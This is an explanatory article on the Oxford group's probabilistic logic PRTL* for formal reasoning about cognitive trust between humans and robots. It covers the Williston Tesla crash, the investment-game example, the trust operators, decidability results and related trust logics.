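# Formal reasoning about trust between humans and robots: the work of Marta Kwiatkowska's Oxford group

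## Why did the group want a formal definition of trust?

From 2016 onwards, the computer scientist Marta Kwiatkowska and her group at the University of Oxford worked on defining trust between people and autonomous machines precisely enough for a computer to calculate with it. Their central result is a logic for writing statements about time, probability, belief and trust, called probabilistic rational temporal logic, or PRTL\*. Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017) presented it in *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The logic deals with cognitive trust, which is one agent's subjective judgement of another's ability and willingness to complete a task. This judgement may lead the first agent to rely on the second. An agent here is anything that acts, such as a passenger, a driverless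 car or a care robot.

The practical problem behind the work is how far humans and robots should rely on one another. In *Defining trust helps robots behave*, a short article from the group, Lahijanian asks how a parent can trust a driverless car to take a child to school, or how anyone can trust a robot to help an elderly relative. In *Cognitive reasoning and trust in human-robot interactions* (2017), Kwiatkowska also asks how much robots should trust people. This matters because a car takes commands from the person inside it, and Kwiatkowska told the news service Science in Poland that drivers sometimes test their cars with foolish commands. She also gave a reason to doubt the car, which is that changing a single pixel can alter how it classifies an image, so it might mistake a red light for a green one.

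### The Williston crash

Huang and Kwiatkowska illustrate misplaced trust with a fatal accident. On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 miles per hour on a highway near Williston, Florida, with Autopilot controlling its steering and speed. A truck turned left across its path. Neither Autopilot nor the car's driver braked, the car went under the trailer, and its driver died.

Huang and Kwiatkowska attribute the crash to overtrust, meaning more trust than the trusted agent's reliability warrants. They add that the driver's "personal motivation and preferences" probably influenced it. They take the facts from a BBC news story about the opening of the US investigation, because the official findings did not yet exist.

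The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, adopted those findings in September 2017. Its report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), lists the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield the right of way and the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. The board also found that Autopilot's design contributed to this overreliance by letting him disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the trip and detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. The owner's manual recommended the system only for limited-access roads, but the car let him switch it on elsewhere, including on the road where he died.

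The Oxford group is therefore right about overtrust, though it was only one of several causes and the machine's design had encouraged it. The findings don't support the remark about motivation and preferences. Investigators could not determine why the driver was inattentive, but they did find a poor understanding of the system's limitations, which suggests a mistaken belief about what the car could do. Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik (2019) still kept the original sentence in the longer journal version of the paper.

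The US car safety regulator tested the same model and found that its automatic braking avoided most rear-end crashes but did not respond effectively to vehicles crossing its path. The regulator found no defect, and none of the manufacturers it asked claimed to have designed such brakes for crossing traffic. A useful measure of trust therefore has to be specific to a task, since a driver could be right to trust the car in a queue and wrong to trust it at a junction a minute later.

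The problem has continued beyond that version of Autopilot. After a very similar fatal crash in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019, the NTSB again named overreliance on automation as part of the probable cause. In September 2026, a Democratic member of Congress was still urging regulators to act on the misuse of Tesla's driving systems, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026).

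### What kind of trust?

Huang and Kwiatkowska begin with a definition from research on organisations. In 1995 Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to what another does, because the trusting party expects the other to do a specific thing that matters to it. Someone who has this expectation without being vulnerable is only predicting what the other will do. The definition applies whether or not the trusting party can monitor or control the other, so a passenger in a car without a steering wheel can trust the car, and so can a driver who could take over at any moment.

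Mayer and his co-authors were describing a willingness. Rino Falcone and Cristiano Castelfranchi, whose theory of social trust appeared in 2001, built on their work and asked which beliefs lie behind it. In their account trust is a mental attitude that consists of beliefs and is always relative to a goal. Suppose that an elderly woman, A, wants a robot, B, to bring her tablets at eight o'clock. The theory separates the following:

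- Competence trust is A's belief that B is able to bring the tablets.
- Disposition trust is A's belief that B is willing to do it. The word needs a loose reading for a machine. A robot may be perfectly able to bring the tablets and still be busy with another person's instructions at eight.
- Dependence concerns A's need for B. It is strong if she cannot get the tablets without the robot, and weak if she could manage alone but is better off with its help.

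Falcone and Castelfranchi also describe a "fulfilment" belief, which the Oxford group leaves out for simplicity. In these terms, the Williston driver's mistake was about competence trust, because Autopilot could not recognise a crossing truck.

The group added degrees to such beliefs. For example, Huang and Kwiatkowska describe a person who trusts an autonomous taxi service "99%", and they want the logic to capture how that figure follows from the person's past experience and preferences.

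Much of the computing literature on trust deals with kinds other than cognitive trust, which draws on experience but also on a judgement about the other agent's mental state and preferences. In security, trust usually rests on credentials, such as the password that lets a user into a website. Online shops and file-sharing networks use experience-based trust, as when a buyer picks a seller with a good rating from earlier customers. Krukow, Nielsen and Sassone had already given experience-based trust a formal, numerical foundation in 2008. Cognitive trust can differ from it when circumstances change. For example, a seller who is about to close the shop has less reason to deliver the last order, so a buyer who knows this may trust the seller less despite a perfect rating.

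### The tools

Calculating with such judgements required four existing ideas, which one game can illustrate. Huang and Kwiatkowska took the game from a 2016 workshop talk by the roboticist Benjamin Kuipers. Alice has 10 dollars and Bob has 5. If Alice withholds her money, both keep what they have. If she invests it with Bob, he turns the combined 15 dollars into 40. He can then share the money, which leaves each of them with 20 dollars, or keep it all, which leaves Alice with none.

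A **stochastic multiplayer game** is a model in which several agents choose actions and chance helps decide the next state. It has a set of agents, a set of states with one or more starting points, a set of actions for each agent, labels for what is true in each state, and a transition function T. Given a state and the agents' joint action, T assigns a probability to every possible next state. Alice and Bob's game needs only five states: the start, "Alice withheld", "Alice invested", "Bob kept" and "Bob shared". Each action in their game has one certain result. For a care robot reaching for a glass, T might instead assign 0.95 to a firm grip and 0.05 to broken glass on the floor.

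An agent's choices can also be random. Its strategy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each possible history. Huang and colleagues define an "active" strategy, under which Alice invests with probability 0.9, and a "passive" one, under which she invests with probability 0.3.

To state claims about such a model exactly, the group started from PCTL\*, a probabilistic temporal logic from the 1990s. It has operators for "in the next step" and "until", from which one can build "eventually" (written ◇) and "always". Another operator, P, compares a probability with a bound. For instance, P≥0.8 ◇ *share* means that the probability that Bob will eventually share is at least 0.8.

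Model checking computes whether a model satisfies a formula of this kind. Suppose Bob always shares when he gets the chance. If Alice is active, the probability of reaching "Bob shared" is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the formula above is true. If she is passive, the probability is 0.3 and the formula is false. If the strategies aren't fixed, the checker uses the worst case, which for an "at least" bound is the lowest probability that any combination of strategies produces. Alice might always withhold, so the lowest probability is 0 and the formula is false. Unlike a road test, which samples some of the things that can happen, model checking covers everything the model allows, but it doesn't establish whether the model resembles the road.

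Game theory predicts that if both players are purely selfish, Bob will not share. In the game's equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only their own choice, Alice withholds her money and Bob keeps what he has. Yet most people who play such games in experiments do invest. Kuipers dealt with this by changing Bob's payoffs, adding 5 for gaining Alice's trust when he shares and subtracting 20 for losing it when he keeps the money. Bob then gets 25 from sharing and 20 from keeping, so in the new equilibrium Alice invests and Bob shares.

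The Oxford group preferred to model the players' states of mind. They drew on the belief-desire-intention (BDI) view of agents, which goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman's 1987 work. On this view, an agent acts on its beliefs, its desires or goals, and its intentions, which are plans it has committed to. In Huang and colleagues' version of the game, Bob has the goal of either an investor, who wants long-term profit, or an opportunist. His intention, either to share or to keep, determines what he does. He intends to share only if he is an investor and believes strongly enough that Alice is active. He cannot see her goals, but he can see what she does, and her decision to invest strengthens his belief that she is active.

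### What earlier logics lacked

Falcone and Castelfranchi had defined their concepts in ordinary prose. Other researchers had since expressed the theory in modal logic, which extends true-or-false logic with operators such as "A believes that" and "it is possible that". Huang and Kwiatkowska cite work by Andreas Herzig and colleagues from 2010 and 2013, and a 2001 paper by Audun Jøsang. They complain that none of this literature is quantitative or considers automatic verification.

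The lack of numbers matters because a logic that can say only whether A trusts B cannot express overtrust, where A trusts B more than B's record justifies. The lack of automatic verification means that somebody has to prove each claim about each system by hand. The complaint about numbers is too sweeping as a description of the earlier literature, however, since Jøsang's logic gives each opinion degrees of belief, disbelief and uncertainty. It does not model the goals and intentions from which another agent's behaviour follows.

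Logics for BDI agents model goals and intentions, but they were hard to automate. Research on them had concentrated on axioms, and the meaning of a formula depended on a complicated structure of possible worlds. Huang and Kwiatkowska knew of only one attempt to apply model checking to them, by Schild in 2000, which ignored the internal structure of the worlds to reduce the task to ordinary temporal logic. Engineers had begun to describe trust between humans and robots as a dynamical system, a quantity that changes over time according to equations. The Oxford group instead wanted trust to change because of particular events and encounters, as it does when Bob keeps the money.

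### The project and its papers

Much of the work took place under Mobile Autonomy, a programme grant from the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council that ran from March 2015 to February 2020. Paul Newman of Oxford's engineering department led the programme. It was worth £5 million, according to The Engineer's *UK research aims for pervasive mobile robotics*, and its industrial partners included Nissan and Network Rail. Its aims were commercial as well as scientific. The Oxford Robotics Institute's *Mobile Autonomy* lists trust, along with safety, durability, scale and cost, among the properties that would make robots viable in society.

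Kwiatkowska led the theme on safety, trust and integrity, whose original plan concerned the machine more than the person. The University of Oxford's *Mobile Autonomy Programme Grant* gives a rescue robot precisely locating a victim as its example of a trustworthy decision, and promises software that is correct by construction. In 2016, the work turned to what a human believes about the robot. Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska's *Social Trust* (2016) cited the Tesla crash as evidence that engineering progress alone does not secure a safe partnership between people and robots. It called for a theory for expressing and reasoning about social trust, and for help from other disciplines in building one.

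The group looked for that help at workshops. Lahijanian reported that they had organised two by the winter of 2017. One of them, Robotics: Science and Systems' *Morality and Social Trust in Autonomy 2017* (2017), took place at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in July 2017. Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska were among the organisers, and the speakers came from philosophy, psychology, sociology and computing. Lahijanian announced a third workshop for the Federated Logic Conference in Oxford. The conference's programme, *FLOC 2018* (2018), has a full day of talks on robot morality, trust and verification on 19 July.

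A 2016 technical report already contained the full logic. The 2017 AAAI paper presented a simplified version that follows a single agent's beliefs and leaves out nested cases, such as Bob's belief about how far Alice trusts him. Kwiatkowska's overview for a wider audience of theoretical computer scientists also appeared in 2017. Maciej Olejnik then joined the project as a doctoral student, and in 2019 Huang and colleagues published the extended account in *ACM Transactions on Computational Logic*, with the derivations, worked examples and full proofs that the conference paper had omitted.

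## How does the logic turn trust into a number?

In PRTL\*, one agent's trust in another is the average probability that the other agent will complete the task. The average covers every situation the trusting agent cannot rule out, weighted by how probable that agent thinks each one is. Calculating it requires a model of what each agent can see, what it wants and what it expects of others. Huang and colleagues call this model an autonomous stochastic multiagent system, and build it by adding parts to a stochastic multiplayer game. Their example is the investment game, in which Alice can hand her money to Bob, who can then share the proceeds or keep them.

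### Hidden goals and intentions

The first addition is partial observation. Each agent has an observation function, which gives what that agent can see in each state of the game. Alice cannot distinguish two states that look the same to her, but she remembers everything she has observed and how many steps have passed.

The players can't see each other's state of mind, which consists of a set of goals and one intention. Goals are abstract attitudes such as selflessness or a taste for risk. They are usually stable, and an agent may hold several that conflict. An intention corresponds to exactly one action strategy, which determines how the agent behaves. Alice's intention follows directly from her goal, so she invests with probability 0.9 if she is active and 0.3 if she is passive. Bob, who is either an investor or an opportunist, forms his intention only after seeing what she does.

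The model then separates physical steps, in which somebody acts, from mental steps, in which somebody changes a goal or an intention. The investment game becomes a sequence of both kinds:

1. Alice adopts a goal.
2. Bob adopts a goal.
3. Alice invests or withholds. If she withholds, the game ends.
4. Bob forms an intention.
5. Bob shares or keeps the money.

For each mental step, the model records which intentions the rules permit and which ones the agent might adopt, given what has happened so far. Bob is always permitted to share after Alice invests, but if he is an opportunist, he never will. The difference between competence trust and disposition trust depends on this distinction.

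### Preference functions

The mental steps do not yet have probabilities that an observer could use. For example, Bob cannot tell from the rules of the game how likely Alice is to be active. The group therefore adds preference functions, which give the probabilities that one agent assigns in advance to another agent's possible goals and intentions. Earlier approaches usually ranked all possible worlds by plausibility, which is impractical when there are infinitely many. A preference function needs only a few numbers for each state. These numbers can come from past experience, personal preferences or social norms, and an agent with no information can treat every option as equally likely.

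In the example, Bob thinks Alice is active with probability 2/3 and passive with probability 1/3. Alice knows nothing about Bob's goals, so she assigns probability 1/2 to his being an investor and 1/2 to his being an opportunist. She expects an investor to share with probability 3/4 and is sure an opportunist will keep the money.

Each agent can now calculate the probability of a whole course of events by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. All agents use the same probabilities for physical steps. An agent uses its own preference function for another agent's mental steps, and treats its own mental steps as certain because it knows its own mind. For example, an active Alice calculates the probability that she invests and Bob shares as 1/2 × 0.9 × 3/4 = 27/80, or about 0.34. An investor Bob, who knows that he will share if she invests, calculates it as (1/3 × 0.3) + (2/3 × 0.9) = 0.7.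 Both results are correct given what each player knows.

### How beliefs change

Agents update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. An agent's belief in a particular history is the probability of that history divided by the total probability of all the histories that would have looked the same to it. When Alice invests, Bob has two histories to consider:

- Alice is passive and invested anyway: 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.1.
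- Alice is active and invested: 2/3 × 0.9 = 0.6.

His belief that she is active is therefore 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.6) = 6/7, or about 0.86, up from 2/3. If she had withheld, the same calculation would have lowered it to 2/9. Bob needs only his previous belief and the new observation to calculate his next belief.

One example in the 2019 article doesn't fit. It tracks Bob's beliefs by a different construction, starts him at 2/3 for *passive*, and leaves the figure unchanged when Alice invests. This reverses the prior of 1/3 for *passive* that Huang and colleagues state elsewhere in the article. Huang's 2017 lecture slides on the same game, *Verification of Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, also give 1/3.

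### Rules that tie intentions to beliefs

The framework links Bob's behaviour to his beliefs through a rule attached to each intention. As an investor, he intends to share only if his belief that Alice is active is above 0.7. That belief starts at 2/3, just below the threshold, and rises to 6/7 after Alice invests, so her decision makes him willing to share if he is an investor. He will share even if she is really passive and happened to invest, because he cannot tell the difference.

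Such rules are necessary because a game that continues indefinitely has infinitely many histories, and nobody could write down an intention for each one. A short list of rules generates the intentions for all of them. In a repeated version of the investment game, the same rule would produce different intentions as Bob's beliefs changed from round to round. A rule may refer only to the agent's own beliefs and trust, because the agent must be able to apply it. It can also make an intention more likely as the agent's degree of belief rises.

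The rules can also depend on trust. In their 2017 version, Huang and colleagues suggest that Alice might invest only if her trust in Bob's willingness to share is at least 0.7. Her trust rises when he shares and falls when he keeps the money, so good experiences make her more inclined to invest. This may help to explain why most people invest.

The method assumes that changes in belief cause changes in goals and intentions, never the reverse. This substantially simplifies human trust, since a tired driver who wants to stop watching the road may come to believe that the car can drive without help.

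### The operators

PRTL\* keeps the temporal and probability operators of PCTL\* and adds operators for states of mind. In the table, φ and ψ stand for statements such as "Bob shares in the next step", and q is a number between 0 and 1.

| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G(Bob) φ | φ holds whichever of his possible goals Bob adopts |
| I(Bob) φ | φ holds whichever of his possible intentions Bob adopts |
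| C(Bob) φ | Bob has at least one permitted intention under which φ holds |
| B≥q(Alice) ψ | Alice believes ψ to degree q or more |
| CT≥q(Alice, Bob) ψ | Alice trusts Bob's ability to bring about ψ to degree q or more |
| DT≥q(Alice, Bob) ψ | Alice trusts Bob's willingness to bring about ψ to degree q or more |

In the full logic, these operators can be nested. For instance, B≥0.7(Bob) DT≥0.5(Alice, Bob) ◇ *share* means that Bob believes, to degree 0.7 or more, that Alice's trust in his willingness to eventually share is at least 0.5. One can query the value itself by replacing the number with a question mark.

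For "at least q" statements, the three values are as follows. Here *h* is a history that Alice cannot distinguish from the real one, be(*h*) is her belief in it, *x* is an intention of Bob's, and Σ means adding up over all such histories:

- **Belief** = Σ be(*h*) × Pr(ψ given *h*)
- **Competence trust** = Σ be(*h*) × the highest Pr(ψ given *h* and *x*) over Bob's *permitted* intentions
- **Disposition trust** = Σ be(*h*) × the lowest Pr(ψ given *h* and *x*) over Bob's *possible* intentions

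The trust statement is true if the value is at least q. Competence trust uses the best permitted intention because ability concerns what Bob could do if he chose. Disposition trust uses the worst of his possible intentions, so Bob counts as willing only if the task gets done whatever he might decide. For "at most q" statements, competence trust uses the intention that gives the lowest value, and disposition trust uses the one that gives the highest.

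These versions of the formulas assume that an agent's state of mind determines how it acts. Strictly, it must determine a single action, which isn't true of Alice because her strategies are random. The calculation still works if it includes the probabilities of her actions. Without the assumption, Pr in an "at least" statement becomes the highest probability that the trusting agent can guarantee no matter what the others do.

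### Three numbers for one question

Suppose Alice is active and has just invested, and we want to know how far she can trust Bob to share. The only action so far was her own, so she has learned nothing about him and still thinks he is equally likely to be an investor or an opportunist.

| Bob's hidden goal | Alice's belief | Chance of sharing under his best permitted intention | Chance of sharing under his worst possible intention | Chance of sharing that Alice expects |
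|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Opportunist | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Weighted average** | | **1** (competence trust) | **1/2** (disposition trust) | **3/8** (belief) |

Alice's competence trust is 1 because Bob is permitted to share whatever his goal. Her disposition trust is only 1/2, since an opportunist won't do it. Her plain belief that he will share is lower still, at 3/8. The remaining difference comes from a mistake about investors: Alice thinks that an investor might keep the money, while Bob's actual rule makes an investor certain to share after she has invested. Huang and colleagues likewise attribute the difference to her inaccurate prior knowledge. (Their derivation swaps the labels of the two histories, which doesn't affect the result because Alice considers them equally likely.)

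The belief figure applies just after Bob has formed his intention. The belief operator holds everyone's state of mind fixed and covers only future physical steps, so there is no basis for predicting Bob's action until he has a plan.

If Alice could see the whole state, including Bob's mind, she would not need to average. The 2019 article proves that belief then reduces to ordinary probability, so B≥q(Alice) ψ is equivalent to P≥q ψ. Competence trust becomes C(Bob) P≥q ψ, which means that Bob has some permitted intention that gives ψ a probability of at least q. Disposition trust becomes I(Bob) P≥q ψ, which means that all his possible intentions do. In 2017 Huang and colleagues stated that both kinds of trust reduce to belief in this case. The later theorem is more convincing, because if Alice knows that Bob is an opportunist, she should still fully trust his ability to share and have no trust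 in his willingness.

### An objection to disposition trust

Trust in this framework is meant to be subjective, but Huang and colleagues themselves raise the objection that disposition trust depends on the intentions Bob might really adopt, which Alice cannot see. For example, if Bob's threshold changes from 0.7 to 0.9, his belief of 6/7 is too low, so even an investor keeps the money. Alice's disposition trust then falls from 1/2 to 0, although nothing she has seen or believes has changed.

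The reply is that the definition uses only the *set* of Bob's possible intentions, not their probabilities, so Alice doesn't get full access to his mind. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The drawback is that an investor who would share 99 times out of 100 contributes nothing to Alice's disposition trust, because keeping the money remains possible.

The article therefore advises modellers to give each agent only one or very few possible intentions at a time, as Bob's threshold rule does. Its stated reason is that disposition trust differs from competence trust only when an agent has fewer possible intentions than permitted ones. The definitions contradict this. If Bob were permitted to share or keep and might do either, competence trust would be 1 and disposition trust 0. The advice is still sensible, because with a single possible intention there are no probabilities to lose.

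There is also an alternative definition, which replaces Bob's real intentions with Alice's preference function and averages over the probabilities she gives them:

- **Alternative disposition trust** = Σ be(*h*) × Σ (Alice's probability for *x*) × Pr(ψ given *h* and *x*)

In the game this gives (1/2 × 3/4) + (1/2 × 0) = 3/8, the same as her plain belief. It uses only information that Alice has, but the group did not adopt it as the main definition because trust can appear inside another agent's belief. Working out what Bob believes about Alice's trust in him would require Bob's estimate of Alice's estimate of him, and the group wanted to avoid such complications at an early stage. The equivalence for disposition trust under certainty would also fail.

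The better definition depends on the purpose. An engineer who knows a robot's decision rules can calculate the original version, which combines the user's uncertainty about the situation with the robot's real dispositions. The alternative seems more suitable for predicting whether a passenger will rely on a car, because passengers act on their own expectations. The two definitions can also converge, because the framework lets agents revise their preference functions using what they know about each other's rules. If Alice learned Bob's rule, her 3/4 would become 1 and her belief would rise to 1/2.

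### Dependence

In 2017, the group also defined two kinds of dependence. A depends strongly on B if A needs B's help, and weakly if A is better off with it. The group changed both definitions in 2019.

Under the 2019 definition, A strongly depends on B for a task if A either believes to the required degree that the task will succeed or has competence trust in B to that degree, but not both. Usually, A does not expect success as things stand, but B could bring it about. With a required degree of 0.7, Alice strongly depends on Bob to share, because her belief is 3/8 and her competence trust is 1.

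In 2017 Huang and colleagues used disposition trust instead, so that A strongly depends on B if A trusts B's *willingness* to the required degree and does not otherwise believe in success. Alice therefore does not depend on Bob at 0.7, because her disposition trust is only 1/2. This definition is closer to the ordinary meaning of "depend", in which a woman who cannot reach her tablets depends on the robot even when it is busy with somebody else's instructions.

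In the 2019 version, weak dependence compares the average chance of success that A expects from B with the best average chance she could achieve by changing her own intention. To calculate the first average, A weights B's permitted intentions by her preference function. Suppose the woman can walk and thinks she would fetch the tablets on time with probability 0.6, but expects the robot to bring them with probability 0.9. She is better off relying on the robot, so she weakly depends on it. The 2017 version compared disposition trust in B with doing nothing. By that standard, she would weakly depend even on a robot that succeeded with probability 0.3, if she had no chance of getting the tablets by sitting still.

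Huang and colleagues also define a form of strong dependence without beliefs or probabilities. It holds when B can adopt one intention that makes the task impossible for A and another that leaves it possible. Their variant of weak dependence compares expected rewards instead of chances of success, which suits the investment game, where the size of Bob's payoff depends on Alice.

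## Which statements about trust can a computer check?

The investment game ends after a few steps, so a person can work out every trust value in it by hand. But people and robots may interact indefinitely, and Huang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can check every PRTL\* statement about every system. The problem is undecidable, which means that every algorithm will give a wrong answer or run forever on some inputs. They also found three restricted versions of the problem that are decidable.

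### The procedure

The procedure starts from a PRTL\* formula and a model of the agents, including the rules that tie their intentions to their beliefs. It has three steps:

1. Derive each agent's mental strategy from its rules. A mental strategy gives the probabilities of the agent's next goals and intentions after every possible history. In the game, this step produces Bob's intention to share if he is an investor and Alice has invested.
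2. Update the preference functions to reflect what the agents know about each other's rules, as when Alice learns Bob's.
3. Check the formula on the resulting model, using the updated preference functions.

The first step also needs beliefs, which it calculates from the original preference functions. The procedure does not repeat this step after the update, so an agent's intentions can rest on beliefs that are out of date by step 3. If the rules impose no conditions, the first two steps are unnecessary.

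### Why remembering everything causes trouble

An ordinary model checker labels each state in a finite list with the formulas that are true there. This method still works for formulas that mention goals and intentions, as long as they don't mention belief or trust and the agents' mental strategies never change.

Beliefs depend on the whole history. In a repeated investment game, Alice might reach the same state whether Bob shared the money for three rounds or kept it for three rounds, but she would trust him more if he had shared. The checker must therefore distinguish between histories, and a game without an end has infinitely many. Replacing each history with the belief it produces doesn't help, because a belief is a set of probabilities, and there are infinitely many possible sets.

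Algorithms can sometimes handle infinitely many cases, so the impossibility needs a separate proof. Huang and colleagues use a known result about probabilistic automata. A probabilistic automaton is like a machine with a finite number of states and a set of buttons. Pressing a button moves the machine between states with fixed probabilities, and some states count as "accepting". The emptiness problem is to decide whether any sequence of presses ends in an accepting state with at least a given probability.

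Suppose a machine has one button, which turns it on with probability 1/2 if it is off and otherwise leaves it on. "On" is the accepting state. Seven presses turn it on with probability 127/128, so the answer for a threshold of 0.99 is yes. For a threshold of 1 the answer is no, but a program that tried longer and longer sequences would never establish this. A better program could answer the question for this machine, but no program can answer it for all machines and all thresholds, a result that Huang and colleagues take from a 1971 book by Paz.

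They then turn any such machine into a PRTL\* model with a single agent, who watches the machine. At each step chance picks a button, with every button equally likely. The observer sees the button but not the internal state. Her belief that the machine is in an accepting state therefore equals the probability that the sequence she has seen leads to one. Now consider this formula:

∃◇ B≥q(Observer) *accepting*

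It means that in some possible future, the observer believes to degree q or more that the machine is in an accepting state. This is true exactly when some sequence of presses reaches the threshold q. An algorithm that could check every PRTL\* formula would therefore solve the emptiness problem, which no algorithm can do.

The model in this proof has only one agent, who makes no choices and follows no rules. The difficulty therefore comes from tracking a hidden state indefinitely, and would remain even if nobody had beliefs about anyone else's beliefs. A similar proof shows that the first step of the procedure is also undecidable. In that proof, the observer may adopt a new intention once her belief reaches the threshold, and the question is whether she can ever do so.

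### Three decidable versions

Computer scientists classify decidable problems by how fast the required time or memory grows with the size of the input:

- **PTIME** (polynomial time): doubling the input multiplies the time by at most a roughly constant factor, such as four or eight.
- **PSPACE** (polynomial space): memory grows in this moderate way, but the time may grow much faster.
- **EXPTIME** (exponential time): the time may double, or worse, with each small addition to the input.

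A problem is "hard" for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and "complete" if it also belongs to the class. The examples below again use the elderly woman who relies on a robot for her tablets.

| Version | A statement it allows | A statement it excludes | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded (BPRTL\*) | Within five steps, her trust in the robot's ability will reach 0.8. | Her trust will eventually reach 0.8, with no deadline. | In EXPTIME, PSPACE-hard |
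| Long-run, one agent (PRTL₁\*) | Whatever happens, her trust will always be at least 0.8. | With probability 0.9 or more, her trust will always be at least 0.8. | PSPACE-complete |
| Almost-sure (PQRTL₁\*) | Once the robot has delivered the tablets, she will eventually be certain of it with probability 0.95 or more. | Once it has delivered them, she will eventually be 90% sure of it with probability 0.95 or more. | PTIME |

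The bounded version leaves out "always", "until" and any "eventually" without a deadline. Each formula therefore covers only a fixed number of future steps, so only finitely many histories matter. The algorithm builds a larger model in which each state also includes everything the agents have observed so far. It can then calculate beliefs from the state alone and label the states in the usual way. The larger model grows exponentially with the number of steps the formula covers but only polynomially with the size of the original model, so checking a fixed formula takes polynomial time.

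This is the only version that includes all three steps of the procedure. It also allows several agents and beliefs about beliefs, up to a fixed depth. But unless the modeller adds a deadline, it excludes the article's leading example of what the logic can express, that one agent "will eventually trust" another to a given degree. Its exact difficulty is unknown, but Huang and colleagues show that it is PSPACE-hard by encoding a known PSPACE-hard problem in which two players take turns setting variables to true or false, and one of them tries to make a logical formula true.

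The long-run version restores "always" and "until" but has strict limits. It covers only one agent's beliefs and trust, which may not appear inside one another or inside a probability operator. It also skips the first two steps, so Bob could not have his rule about sharing. A belief or trust statement must have the same value whenever the agent considers the same set of states possible. This condition prevents probability from moving back and forth between hidden states, which Huang and colleagues identify as the source of the undecidability. There are only finitely many sets of states, and the algorithm can save memory by generating the cases as it needs them.

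The last condition excludes much of what the framework was meant to describe. Suppose Alice plays many rounds with Bob, who may be an investor or an opportunist. Her trust rises each time he shares, but because both types sometimes share, she still considers both possible. Her trust could therefore pass 0.8 without any change in what she considers possible, which the condition forbids.

The almost-sure version allows only statements of one form: whenever something is true, the agent will eventually, with a probability that meets some bound, be certain of it or fully trust another agent to bring it about. That something must also stay true once it has happened, as with "the robot has delivered the tablets". "The robot is holding the tablets" is excluded because the robot can put them down.

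To check such a statement, the algorithm runs two copies of the model that produce the same observations, but in the second copy the event never happens. It finds situations from which the copies will produce the same observations with the same probabilities forever, since an agent in such a situation can never become certain. It then calculates the probability of reaching one of them. Comparing two probabilistic automata in this way takes polynomial time, even though it is undecidable whether a single automaton accepts any sequence with a probability above a given threshold.

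### The assumptions

The procedure assumes that an agent's state of mind fixes its next action. Once everybody's goals and intentions are settled, only chance affects what happens next, and the model becomes a Markov chain, in which the current state determines the probabilities of the next one. Efficient methods already exist for checking Markov chains. The assumption suits a robot whose decision rules an engineer knows better than it suits people, because a driver may intend to watch the road and fail to do it. A modeller can treat such lapses as random, like Alice's choices in the game, but somebody must then estimate how often they happen.

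The framework also assumes that agents remember every observation and know how many steps have passed, although people do neither. This assumption makes the model less realistic and, unlike most simplifying assumptions, makes the calculation harder.

Two further assumptions concern what agents can observe about one another:

- Agents always know which actions and intentions are open to the others. A driver therefore cannot be unsure whether the car has the option of braking for a crossing truck. The modeller has to describe the driver as unsure whether the braking would work.
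- Agents notice when another agent changes a goal or an intention, although they may not see what it has changed to. This does no harm in the investment game, where the order of the steps is fixed. A passenger usually has no way of knowing when a car revises its plan.

Any beliefs used in the rules that produce intentions must also be about the present state, so Alice's decision to invest can depend on whether she believes that Bob is an investor, but not directly on whether she believes that he will share later.

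### Is there a model checker?

In 2019, Huang and colleagues called a model checker the natural next step. They planned to base it on the bounded version, because strong restrictions make the other two less practical. They also proposed to give agents a fading memory, since people tend to remember recent experiences better. If agents completely forgot sufficiently old experiences, the general problem would become decidable. This seems their most promising proposal, because it would both correct an unrealistic assumption and remove the main obstacle to calculation.

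No model checker for PRTL\* appears to have been published by late 2026. Simulation software based on the framework exists, written in the programming language WebPPL, but it only samples what might happen. Kwiatkowska helped to create PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker, and its extension for games, PRISM-games, so the lack of a model checker for PRTL\* isn't due to inexperience.

Memory causes the same difficulty in related software. Kamiński, Jamroga and Kurpiewski (2026), in *PSTV*, write that few tools exist for stochastic systems with several agents. They list PRISM, PRISM-games and another checker, Storm, but don't mention trust in connection with any of them. Their own tool checks what agents can achieve when they see only part of the system. It handles only agents with no memory beyond their current local state, because perfect memory would make the problem undecidable.

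Even so, the models grow quickly. In a simple voting example with five voters, Kamiński and colleagues' model had 66,855 states, and checking one probabilistic property took almost nine minutes on a server with 96 processors. With six voters, their tool could not build the model within three hours. Their problem differs from checking PRTL\* because their tool has to search for a strategy that works, but a trust checker would also have to handle hidden information and rapidly growing models.

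### Other logics of trust

Researchers at Concordia University in Montreal have built working tools by defining trust more simply. In 2020, Drawel, Bentahar and colleagues presented a logic called BT in *Formalizing Group and Propagated Trust in Multi-Agent Systems*. Each agent keeps a record with one value for every other agent. The checker counts A as trusting B about a claim if the claim is true in every other state the system can reach where A's value for B is the same as it is now.

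BT also covers trust in groups and along chains. For example, if A trusts B about the statement that B trusts C to deliver some goods, then A has "propagated" trust in C to deliver them. PRTL\* has no operators for this.

The BT tool translates the model and the formula into an older temporal logic without trust, then passes them to the established model checker NuSMV. The translated model is less than three times the size of the original. Drawel and colleagues tested the tool on a protocol for orders between buyers and sellers. The check took 0.4 seconds with 33 agents. With 66 agents, the model had about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ states and the check took 31 minutes on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory.

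These results show that software can check trust statements about very large systems, but this is possible because BT leaves out probabilities, goals and intentions. Trust in BT is either present or absent, as in the earlier logics without degrees of trust. BT also includes no account of where the values in an agent's record come from.

Members of the same team addressed the first of these limits in other work. *Computationally Grounded Quantitative Trust with Time* (Drawel, Bentahar and Qu, 2020) added degrees of trust between individuals and tested a model checker on a health-care scenario. Another tool, the open-source *MV-Checker*, verifies systems with trust and commitment protocols when information about them is uncertain or inconsistent.

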